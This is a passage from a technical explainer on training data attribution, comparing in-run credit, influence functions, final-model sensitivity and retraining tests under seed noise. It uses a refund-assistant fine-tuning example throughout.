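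Forgetting can also make the two quantities differ. The GPT-2 models of Speck and Shepard briefly learned the story of an invented pianist but showed no detectable trace of it by the end of training. In-run accounting would attribute the early gain to the inserted text and the later forgetting to the examples that followed.

A high in-run score for a page therefore means that the wrong refund answer became more likely when the model trained on that page. The page is worth investigating, but the finished model might have given the wrong answer even without it. To find out, the engineer needs to rerun training without the page and with the same random choices, or use a method such as MAGIC if the run is short and smooth enough.

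Pruthi and colleagues point out that credit has an advantage over single removals when the data contain many copies of a page. In-run scores can identify the whole group because they credit each copy for the change at its own step.

It remains unclear how often the credit given to a language model's training examples disagrees with the effect of removing them. Wang and colleagues retrained GPT-2 only in a data-cleaning experiment, after removing a large group of texts. They also tested whether the scores could be used to find the source of a rewritten passage among about 320,000 training texts. The source ranked 32nd on average when the passage was heavily paraphrased and 146th when it only had a similar topic. In the second case, a search based on matching words ranked the source at about 20,900th. The scores clearly reflect more than shared wording, but this test doesn't show whether they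 predict the effect of removing a text.

### Contributions at different stages of training

Wang and colleagues used a passage of mathematical text to follow how credit shifted between parts of the Pile over GPT-2's first 10,000 updates. Papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages received positive credit during the first few updates, then became harmful by this measure and finally settled near zero. They suggest that web pages help a model learn basics such as grammar, which it needs before it can benefit from more specialised text.

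The average credit per text also shrank towards zero as training went on, partly because the method's credits add up to the fall in loss. The loss falls fastest at the start, so early examples share more credit, whether or not the finished model still depends on them.

By contrast, the data value embeddings for Pythia-410M, which approximate the effect of removing an example, showed influence rising again towards the end of training. A late example may lower the loss only slightly, but few later steps remain to undo its effect. The GPT-2 measurements cover only the first 2 per cent of a run of 500,000 updates, so they cannot show whether credit also rises late in training.

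## What the final weights alone can tell

MAGIC, data value embeddings and in-run credit all need either a record of the training run or the ability to repeat it. People other than the developer usually have neither. Suppose the company bought its refund assistant from a contractor, who delivered the final weights and the training texts but no checkpoints, seed or data order. Anyone who downloads an open model is in a similar position, and often lacks the training data too.

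Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the question changes with the level of access. Someone who can rerun training can study what the algorithm does with an example, and someone with checkpoints can trace the example's effect through the run. Someone with only the final model can study how that model responds to the example, but not how the example affected training.

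### Two histories, one model

The two-step case, in which a pulls the single weight θ towards 2 and b pulls it much harder towards 1, shows what is missing. Two runs with different starting weights and data orders can end in exactly the same place:

| Starting θ | Order | Final θ with a | Final θ without a | Effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, then b | 1.40 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| 1/3 | b, then a | 1.40 | 1.33 | +0.07 |

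The two runs have the same data and the same final model, so any score computed from these alone is the same for both and must be wrong for at least one.

Two training runs of a large network almost never end at exactly the same weights, so the weights may contain traces of their training history. The usual methods evaluate a formula at the final weights without using any such traces, and the formula does not include the step at which the model was trained on an example. This is why Wang and colleagues complain that identical copies of a page get identical scores.

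### Gradient, inverse curvature, gradient

The best-known formula of this kind is the classical influence function. Let J be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training ended where J is lowest. If the weight on the policy page's loss ℓ is reduced by ε, training minimises J − εℓ instead. Setting ε to 1/N removes the page.

1. At the new lowest point the slope is zero, so ∇J − ε∇ℓ = 0.
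2. Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) − g = 0, where H is the curvature of J and g is the page's gradient.
3. Solving for the change in the weights gives dθ/dε = H⁻¹g, so removing the page moves the weights by about H⁻¹g/N.
4. Multiplying by ∇m, the gradient of the behaviour measure, turns the shift in weights into a shift in behaviour.

With the sign convention used so far, the result is

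removal effect ≈ −(1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ g

The gradient g describes how training on the page would push the weights. The inverse curvature shrinks that push in directions of high curvature, where training on the other examples would soon undo it, and enlarges it in directions of low curvature.

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point, that training reached it, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing one example is a small enough change for a straight-line estimate. In the one-weight model, the average loss of a and b is lowest at θ = 1.0625. The formula's estimate of the effect of a there is +0.059, close to the true +0.0625. At 1.40, where both runs in the table stopped, the estimate is +0.0375, which is too small for one run and has the wrong sign for the other.

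Large networks break most of these assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that H may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined.

### Making the curvature usable

Practitioners therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. Damping then adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which removes the zeros and makes the matrix invertible.

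Even so, nobody can invert such a matrix directly for a large network. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA approximate the product (G + λI)⁻¹g without building the matrix. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs and error signals are unrelated. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a matrix of 10¹² entries to two matrices of a million entries each, which are easy to invert. Another pass over the data then corrects the curvature values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

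### Local re-optimisation

Two years before SOURCE, Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why influence functions predict retraining well for logistic regression but badly for neural networks (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, 2022). For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and split the gap between prediction and retraining into five parts.

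Three of these parts arise because an influence function measures something different from retraining. Retraining starts from the initial weights, while an influence function describes a change that starts from the final ones. Damping holds the weights near where they were. And because the network has not finished learning, more training changes it for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The other two parts are errors, one from the straight-line estimate and one from the solver. In every task, the first three parts outweighed these errors, and for most networks the errors were at least ten times smaller.

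Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the damped formula does answer. Starting from the final weights, find the weights that minimise

change in predictions − (1/N) × loss on the example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the final weights

The change in predictions is averaged over the training set and measured against the finished model's own outputs rather than the true labels. Subtracting the example's loss pushes the model to do worse on that example. For the refund assistant, this means unlearning the policy page while changing everything else as little as possible. This is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Without the subtracted loss, the final weights are already the best solution, even if training stopped early, so the PBRF doesn't need a converged model.

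The table gives rank correlations between influence-function predictions and three kinds of measured change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Training on from the final weights | Local re-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
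| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and all the results for retraining from the initial weights are well below that. This retraining reused the original run's initial weights, so the results give little support for reading the scores as run-specific effects. They are weaker evidence about averaged effects, because one retraining per example is too noisy to test them.

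The high correlations with local re-optimisation are partly by design, since, as Wei and colleagues object, the PBRF's unusual objective was tailored to resemble influence functions. The agreement does show that the straight-line estimate and the solver work reasonably well. The PBRF's usefulness depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues found it useful for spotting mislabelled examples, a task that doesn't require knowing what would have happened in another run.

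### Sensitivity in place of contribution

Wei and colleagues propose a more ordinary standard, further training. One copy of the finished model trains on all the data and another trains without the example. With the sign converted,

sensitivity = mean of (m after further training on all the data − m after further training without the example)

Most models would change with further training anyway, and the subtraction adjusts for that. The mean is over random data orders in the further training. The original run stays fixed, so the result is not the effect averaged over retraining.

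In the one-weight model, one further step on both examples takes θ from 1.40 to 0.86, and a step on b alone takes it to 0.80, so the sensitivity to a is +0.06. If training continues until θ settles in both cases, the sensitivity is +0.0625. Both values are the same for the two histories in the table, so the outsider can measure them, but neither equals the effect of a in the run that started from 0.

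Several existing scores approximate this quantity. For a very short period of further training, a linear estimate gives the dot product of the example's gradient and the behaviour measure's gradient, which is TracIn at the last checkpoint. Including the curvature gives a damped influence function. With very heavy damping, the curvature hardly matters and both scores rank examples in the same order.

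Wei and colleagues tested the approximations on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 images, and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 each for CIFAR-10 and SST-2. For each omitted example, they repeated the further training with 100 different data orders. For BERT on SST-2, this took 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. They compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

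The gradient dot product often matched well at first, but the match worsened with further training. Scores from conjugate gradient and LiSSA, which use the curvature, held steady or improved, but never matched as well as the dot product did at its peak. Averaging over more data orders improved the match, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

For images and text the similarity was much lower, and Wei and colleagues concede that those scores may not resemble the results of further training at all. In the BERT experiment, almost every example had a sensitivity near zero, with one or two clear exceptions at either end. On the two tabular regression datasets, the team also retrained from scratch without each example, and the scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results of that retraining.

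The standard leaves open how long the further training should last. This choice can matter a lot, because for Li and colleagues' clothing classifier, the rankings after one step were almost unrelated to those after training had fully settled. A sensitivity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of further training it represents.

### When training forgets its history

Under some conditions, the final weights contain most of the information needed for a run-specific derivative. Suppose a model has nearly settled, and let r be the shift in one weight caused by slightly downweighting a training example. In unrolled differentiation, each step changes r to (1 − ηH)r + ηg, where η is the step size, H is the curvature and g is the example's gradient. If η is 0.1, H is 2 and g is 1, each step removes a fifth of the old shift and adds 0.1, so r approaches 0.5 whether it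 started at 0 or at −3. This limit is g/H, the value given by the influence function, and it doesn't depend on the earlier history. In a flat direction, where H is 0, the old shift never fades.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for SGD on losses with many low points. If a run converges to a local minimum, the response from unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a possible remainder in the flat directions. The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it does require the following:

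- The loss curvature and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- At the minimum, the example does not push the weights in a flat direction. If it did, the response would grow without limit.
- Curvatures at the minima are either zero or clearly different from zero.
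- Training with extremely small steps would converge quickly enough from anywhere near the minima.

They checked the result on the small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9, and they agreed better when the step size was smaller. The behaviour measure barely changed along the flat directions, so the remainder made little difference.

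Taken literally, the theorem is about one run, and it supports interpreting the derivative as specific to that run once the run has settled. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead draw a conclusion about the distribution of trained models, using the theorem to justify shifting each of many models by its own influence function. Their use is safer because fully removing an example may send an individual run to a different minimum, which a derivative cannot predict, and because the remainder in the flat directions depends on a training history that the outsider doesn't have.

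A second theorem supports only the distributional reading because it involves no training history. It treats trained models as draws from a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. As this distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, influence functions give the best small shift from the distribution with a training example to the one without it. The proof assumes that the example's loss is the same at all the lowest-loss weights, which excludes cases where removing the example makes one solution more likely than another. Such cases are a main reason for studying distributions.

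Either way, an outsider with one set of weights has only one draw, too few to estimate a mean or a variance. Language models also tend to be far from meeting the theorem's conditions, since their training often stops before it settles. In Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model, the computed sensitivity grew with every step further back in training. It would have shrunk if the effect of earlier training had faded as the theorem describes.

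### Controlled tests on language models

A score can fail to predict retraining and still point to useful texts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the text and another on only the text without that property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

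For grammar, each question compared a correct sentence with a faulty one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking ordered training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the faulty one. At the largest training size, with the best methods, up to 86 per cent of the top ten training sentences had the relevant property for test sentences like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51 per cent for two other constructions and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right sentences for reflexives every time, but did worse than the best influence method on two of the other constructions and on facts.

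The best scores for facts were 35 per cent on a collection of openly licensed text and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction, did best on grammar. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

A sentence without the property may still have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to match "himself" with "boy". On Wikipedia, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned both of the fact's entities, and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some of these may have taught the model which answers are common. Others were fragments, such as a place name and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they normalised the scores.

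Chance may also have affected which facts they tested. On the openly licensed text, filtering lowered accuracy on 601 facts from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent, a net loss of about 22 facts. But 52 facts went from right to wrong, so about 30 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by the removal of competing answers. However, the two models also trained on their data in different orders, and there was only one seed. Some of the 52 facts may therefore have been lost by chance rather than through filtering, and no attribution method could trace those losses to the filtered sentences.

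Sindlinger and colleagues summarise other recent tests, whose results are similarly mixed. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact. Quirke and colleagues (2026) compared scores with leave-one-out effects in fine-tuning and found that K-FAC and EK-FAC came closer to those effects than TrackStar did. Most of these tests measure only whether a method retrieves relevant texts, not whether it predicts what removing them would do.

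### What to call the score

A score computed from the final weights estimates the model's sensitivity to an example. Whoever reports it should say which change it refers to, such as a short stretch of further training or a local re-optimisation with a given amount of damping. If training converged, the score may also approximate the run-specific derivative. The average score over several independently trained models can estimate the average effect over retraining, provided that retraining tests support this use for that kind of model.

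The score should not be called the example's contribution to the model or the effect of removing it from the original run. Like a TracInCP score, it can be high for a text that was never in the training data. The engineer with the contractor's model can report that its refund answer appears sensitive to the old policy page. To say that the page caused the wrong answer, she would need the contractor's training records or a faithful rerun.

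## Whether scores from one run hold for another

Engineers often want to reuse one model's attribution scores for the next model, but the scores may not hold. In 2023, Nguyen, Seo and Oh retrained image classifiers with and without single examples and found that one example's effect was often smaller than the variation due to the initial weights and the batches. Pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, and they advised people to trust attribution scores only for those pairs.

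Because the random choices varied in both models of each comparison, it is hard to tell whether the other examples had little effect in every run or large effects that cancelled out across runs. Telling these cases apart requires accurate estimates of each example's effect in several individual runs.

### The same texts in different runs

Lee and colleagues came close to this in *MathaMAGICal*. On models with 86 million parameters, they used MAGIC to score the same 512-token blocks of text in short stretches of training that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping (the small constant that smooths Adam's update). They then compared how each stretch ranked the blocks:

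| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original and larger batches | +0.091 |
| Original and damped Adam | +0.020 |
| Original and Muon, a different optimiser | +0.005 |
| Larger batches and damped Adam | −0.010 |
| Larger batches and Muon | +0.012 |
| Muon and damped Adam | +0.040 |

The correlation between runs with different seeds was 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5 per cent of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

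Inaccurate scores could explain some of this low agreement, but probably not most of it. With larger batches, damping or Muon, MAGIC's predictions reached an LDS of at least 0.84. Predictions for random subsets can only be that good if the scores of individual blocks roughly match their real effects. If two sets of scores each match their own run but not each other, the effects must differ between the runs.

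If each run's effects are the averaged effects plus independent deviations of the same typical size, the correlation between two runs is the share of the variation among blocks that the averaged effects account for. Under this assumption, the averaged effects account for less than a tenth of the variation among blocks in any one run.

Changing the run reordered the blocks more than changing the test question did. Within a single stretch of training, agreement between the block rankings for eight arithmetic problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.42.

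These figures may exaggerate how much effects differ in ordinary training. Changing the batch size or optimiser changes the algorithm, so only the comparison between seeds bears directly on the averaged effect. Each distinct problem in the arithmetic text also appears about five times, and which of several near-copies matters most may be largely chance. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues found that scores agreed less between runs when the data repeated problems more often.

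### What recurs for whole families of text

Lee and colleagues also grouped the blocks into families, one for web text and one for each of the four kinds of arithmetic text. They measured how often each family appeared among the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks, relative to its share of the data. A value of 1 is what chance would give. This pattern did recur across seeds and settings. In the larger model, with 152 million parameters, the values were as follows when it first began to solve the test problems:

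| Family | Among the most helpful | Among the most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Single facts | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Verbal instructions | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Worked examples are over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so what recurs is the size of the effects, not their direction. Suppose the blocks in one family have effects of +10 or −10, those in another have effects of +1 or −1, and every sign is chosen at random in each run. The first family will fill both ends of the ranking every time, even though no block's score in one run predicts its score in the next. The measured average score of a family was small and changed sign between stretches of training.

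Lee and colleagues tested whether a family helps overall by deleting it and retraining from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 of 200 test problems. For each family, they removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds. For the control, they removed 3,200 random blocks instead.

| Removed | Problems solved out of 200, by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
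| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| Code | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| Verbal instructions | 142, 143, 146 | 144 |
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |

The collapse without worked examples is far larger than any difference between seeds. It also occurred in the smaller model and in two models trained on only web text or only code before any arithmetic. The format is probably part of the reason, since worked examples are the only family written in the same layout as the test. Without them, the model may still be able to calculate but no longer be able to set out its answer in that layout.

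The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Deleting an arithmetic family lowers the share of arithmetic in the data to 43 per cent, while random deletion leaves it at 50. Some of the losses for single facts, code and verbal instructions may therefore come from having less arithmetic of any kind. Deleting web text raises the share to 57 per cent, so some of the gain from that deletion may come from having more arithmetic.

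The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by their presence among the most helpful blocks as by the damage from deleting them. A random order would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best, although the smaller model gave the same order. Adding up each family's scores would have been a poor guide to the damage, because the positive and negative scores largely cancel. MAGIC estimates the effect of small removals over a short stretch, and deleting a whole family for eight passes is a larger and longer change.

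### Results that carried over

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues used scores from one run to clean the data for another. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on part of the Pile, an already filtered dataset, and scored each text by how much it lowered the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative scores. They removed these and trained a new model for 10,000 steps with the same settings. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 per cent fewer steps than the original.

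The removed texts included pages of blank space and strings of meaningless numbers, which probably don't help any model, whatever its seed. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suggest these merely differed from the validation texts. Removing texts based on scores from influence functions, which used only the finished model, also sped up training, though slightly less, so even crude scores seem good enough for removing the worst text.

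The account of the experiment mentions neither repeated seeds nor a comparison with random removal. The lack of repeated seeds is the larger problem, because without repeated runs we cannot tell how much of the 25 per cent is due to chance. Removing texts at random would probably have changed little, since the new run needed at most 160,000 texts at 16 per step and had no shortage of data.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in data affect small and large models alike. They trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and data selected for particular tasks. If a collection gave a small model a low loss on a test, it usually gave the largest model a low loss too. This held even for a model with 57 million parameters, trained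 with 175 times less compute than the largest. The match was less reliable for the smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, on two sets of trivia and reading questions.

These models differ in size, so they can't share initial weights. The agreement therefore also shows that the effect of choosing one whole collection over another holds when the random choices change. But the ten collections differ so much that nobody would expect a change of seed to hide the difference between training on Wikipedia and on computer code.

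Khaddaj and colleagues also scored individual training images, using TRAK with eight models of each size. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, scores from the largest network predicted that network's behaviour with an LDS of 0.21. Scores from networks up to a thousand times smaller still reached 0.19. TRAK's predictions seem to carry over almost completely between sizes, but they capture only a small part of the behaviour. The low LDS reflects both TRAK's errors and randomness in the retrained models, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

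Scores averaged over three language models of each size were used to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data beat random data at every scoring-model size tested. The advantage began to shrink when the scoring models used about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

### Group size, averaging and the behaviour measure

Group size may explain most of the gap between these successes and the near-zero correlations for single blocks. Suppose the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, and each text's effect has a standard deviation of σ. A text that looks harmful by 2σ in the first run is then expected to do 0.05 × 2σ = 0.1σ of harm in the second, give or take about σ, so the first score is almost useless for predicting the effect of a single text.

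With 10,000 such texts, the expected harm adds up to 1,000σ. Independent deviations partly cancel and add up to only about 100σ, so removing the whole group would almost certainly help. This calculation assumes that effects add up, which becomes less accurate as one removes more data. Even so, the same scores could be useless for explaining a mistake in the next model but useful for cleaning its data.

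Averaging the scores over several runs before using them is another possible explanation. If single runs correlate at ρ, two separate averages over n runs each correlate at

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, averaging over eight runs raises the correlation to about 0.30, and averaging over 100 runs raises it to 0.84. TRAK's averaging over models can therefore make its scores hold better across runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw an improvement when they averaged influence scores over ten seeds before removing images, which is consistent with this. But averaging can't explain the Pile result, which used scores from one run. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that scores are accurate. The steadier scores of f-INE, for instance, have not yet been tested against retraining.

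The studies also measured behaviour differently. Wang and colleagues used the loss on a broad validation set, while Lee and colleagues scored text against a handful of arithmetic problems. A broad measure averages out some of the quirks of single questions. However, Khaddaj and colleagues found that when the whole training collection changed, small and large models also agreed on most individual questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They agreed less on individual reading questions. Models can therefore agree even on a narrow measure if the change in the data is large enough.

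These conclusions are inferences from experiments that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would take the scores from one run, delete groups of one, 100 and 10,000 texts, and retrain after each deletion with the same set of new seeds. Repeating the test with scores averaged over several runs, and with both a single question and a broad set of questions, would show how much group size, averaging and the range of questions each contribute.

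### How seed noise limits the test score

A poor result in a retraining test doesn't always mean the scores are poor. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) work out how noise affects the LDS when every retrained model has a fresh seed.

Let F(S) be the average behaviour of models trained on a subset S. This is what an averaged method should predict. A tester who trains R models on S and takes their mean observes F(S) plus some leftover noise. The noise has nothing to do with the prediction, so it leaves the covariance between prediction and outcome unchanged. But it increases the variance of the outcomes, which lowers the correlation. Even a perfect prediction of F(S) can only reach

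highest possible correlation = 1 / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the noise variance of a single model divided by the variance of F(S) across subsets. If λ = 9, the limit is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with one model per subset and 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 with ten. The formula applies to the Pearson correlation, and the limit for rank correlations is slightly lower.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models, each trained on random halves of its data. The limits in this table follow from their estimates:

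| Model and data | λ | Limit with 1 model | With 5 models | With 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The language models may be less noisy than the image classifier because they start from pretrained weights, and so share much of their training history, while the classifier starts from random weights. Training a language model from scratch could produce a much larger λ.

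Removing less data also lowers the limit. If effects add up, the signal variance is about 25 times smaller when subsets leave out 1 per cent of the data rather than half. With the same noise, λ for the image classifier would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a perfect averaged prediction could reach only 0.11 with one fresh model per subset. Tests of MAGIC can use 1 per cent removals and one model per subset because they repeat the original random choices.

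Repeating those choices favours run-specific methods in turn. Suppose λ is 9 and all the seed noise consists of differences in how the runs respond to the removed data. Two methods, each perfect at its own task, would then get these correlations:

| Perfect prediction of | Original random choices repeated | One fresh model per subset | Mean of ten fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run-specific effects | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
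| The averaged effects | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The run-specific method does worst on fresh models because its predictions and the outcomes reflect the peculiarities of different runs. Even with unlimited fresh models per subset, it would reach only 0.32. The choice of retraining test can therefore determine which method does best.

Some seed noise is harmless, however. A seed may raise the loss equally on every subset, which doesn't change the subsets' order if they all use that seed. In their GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues reused each seed across all subsets, then subtracted each seed's average before estimating the noise. The experiment still doesn't test run-specific effects, because removing half the texts changes the batches even when the seed is the same.

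### Correcting the test score

Training more models on each subset reduces the noise but leaves less compute for other subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and remove its effect from the score:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. Measure how much models trained on the same subset differ, and average this variance over all subsets.
3. Divide it by the number of models per subset and subtract the result from the variance of the subset means. This leaves an estimate of the signal variance.
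4. Recompute the correlation with the signal variance in place of the observed variance.

Suppose a tester trains two models on each subset, the subset means have a variance of 0.55, and the variance between models trained on the same subset is 0.90. The signal variance is then 0.55 − 0.90/2 = 0.10. An observed correlation of 0.30, corrected for training noise, is 0.30 × √(0.55/0.10) = 0.70.

The correction becomes unstable when the estimated signal is tiny, so in their experiments Vary and colleagues never let the signal estimate fall below a quarter of the observed variance. In this example, that rule would give 0.60 instead of 0.70, so the corrected score would still be too low.

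With the correction, Vary and colleagues needed two to five times fewer retrainings to match the accuracy of the standard LDS with five seeds per subset. On the image classifier, correcting two models per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20. Their error bounds also imply that the correction is better for larger budgets. Halving the error takes about four times as many retrainings with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging, even if the tester chooses the best number of seeds.

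The attribution method also adds noise, since it scores the same example differently on different trained models. Vary and colleagues measured this variation across a few models and used it to forecast the LDS of scores averaged over many. Two models were usually enough for a forecast within 0.01 of the measured value, but TRAK needed five when each set of scores came from a single image classifier.

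With few subsets, the usual rank correlation also tends to come out too close to zero. If the true value is 0.60 and the data are roughly normal, the average result is about 0.49 with four subsets and 0.56 with twelve. A formula from 1948 removes this bias by combining the rank correlation with Kendall's tau. On the image classifier, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Even four subsets gave a typical error of about 3 per cent when the results were averaged over 2,000 test images. An engineer with only one wrong refund answer can't average out errors this way, so she still needs many subsets.

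These corrections estimate how well a method predicts average behaviour. They treat every difference between seeds as noise, including the differences that a run-specific method is supposed to explain.

### Matching the retraining test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| This model would have behaved differently without the text | Repeat the original random choices with the text left out; to test many scores at once, train one model per random subset |
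| Training on this text changes the behaviour on average | Use fresh random choices, with many models per subset or a correction for noise |
| Deleting these texts will improve the next model | Compare several new models trained without them with several trained without a random group of the same size |
| Scores from a small model apply to a large one | Retrain the large model on different subsets and compare its behaviour with the small model's predictions |

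Passing one of these tests is weak evidence for the other claims, as the disagreement between MAGIC's rankings from different runs shows.

In deletion tests, the texts chosen at random should also be of the same kind as those chosen by score. Suppose an engineer uses her scores to pick 500 refund pages to delete, and compares the result with deleting 500 random pages. The two retrained models will differ in how much refund text they were trained on, as well as in which refund pages. To test whether her scores picked the right pages, she should compare against deleting 500 random refund pages.

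## Choosing the right question when debugging a model

An engineer with a faulty model may want to explain its behaviour, choose data for the next training run, or repair the model she has. These tasks require different measures of a training example's effect, and a score that is accurate for one task can mislead her in another.

### Explaining, retraining and repairing

When a customer asks why the assistant promised ninety days, the question is about one finished training run. That run's random choices are fixed, so the engineer needs the run-specific effect. She also needs it if the company wants to know which supplier's text caused the incident.

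When she chooses pages to leave out of the next training run, she needs the averaged effect, because nobody knows yet what random choices that run will involve. The average should cover only the choices that will change. If the company keeps its pretrained model and repeats only the fine-tuning, she should average over fine-tuning runs that start from those pretrained weights. A page may have a consistent effect on models that start from these weights but a different effect on other models.

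To repair the present weights without retraining, the engineer needs to know how sensitive they are to further training: which training would change the refund answer, and what else it would change. The page that caused the error may be of little use, because other texts may have reinforced the same figure since. Training on a newly written, correct refund page may fix the answer even though that page played no part in the original training. Scores from the final weights suit this task well, despite their limits as evidence about the original run. She should still try the repair several times, because further training also uses a random data order, which can affect the result. She should also check related answers, since a model trained hard on a thirty-day refund limit may start to give thirty days for warranty claims.

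### Two errors from one mix-up

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain ten outdated pages that give the ninety-day limit, along with many correct ones. An outdated page causes the fault only if it comes so late in training that few correct pages follow to undo its effect. Suppose each outdated page has a 5 per cent chance of coming that late. If, for simplicity, we treat these chances as independent, the fault appears in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent of runs.

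In the deployed run, an old FAQ page came in one of the last batches and caused the fault. Without it, the same run would have produced a model that answers correctly. If the engineer deletes only the FAQ and trains again, each of the other nine outdated pages has a 5 per cent chance of coming late, so the fault appears in 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 per cent of runs, almost as often as before.

An engineer who looks only at averages can make the opposite error. The FAQ's averaged effect is only 40 − 37 = 3 percentage points, the same as for each of the other nine pages. The engineer would wrongly conclude that the FAQ did not cause the fault, and would find no likelier cause among the other pages.

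The ten pages together have an averaged effect of 40 points. A search for single examples with a large averaged effect would miss them, so she should also look for groups of similar texts before the next training run.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

Now suppose the engineer doesn't know about the ten pages. She knows only that the deployed model gives the wrong limit, and that the company made the model by fine-tuning an open one on 20,000 support texts.

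Before she trains anything, she checks the assistant's instructions and the documents it looks up while answering, since a wrong figure there could cause the fault by itself. She also decides to call a model faulty if it gets more than half of 200 sampled answers to differently worded refund questions wrong. The deployed model gets 70 per cent wrong.

She then replays the original run with nothing changed. If the fault doesn't come back, the replay didn't reproduce the original run, perhaps because someone edited the data file or updated a library. She has to find the difference before she can learn anything from further replays.

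Next she retrains the model ten times on the unchanged data with fresh seeds. She doesn't count the deployed run among the ten, because she picked it for having the fault.

- **The fault appears in all ten.** With 95 per cent confidence, it occurs in at least 74 per cent of runs. She should test the open model before fine-tuning, because all ten runs started from it and may have inherited the fault. If that model is sound, she should look for examples or groups with a large averaged effect.
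- **The fault appears in none.** The 95 per cent upper bound on its frequency is still 26 per cent, because a fault that occurs in 26 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of staying away ten times in a row. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take 59 clean runs. However, she now has ten models without the fault, and the company could release one of them after the usual tests.
- **The fault appears in some.** Four out of ten, for instance, is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

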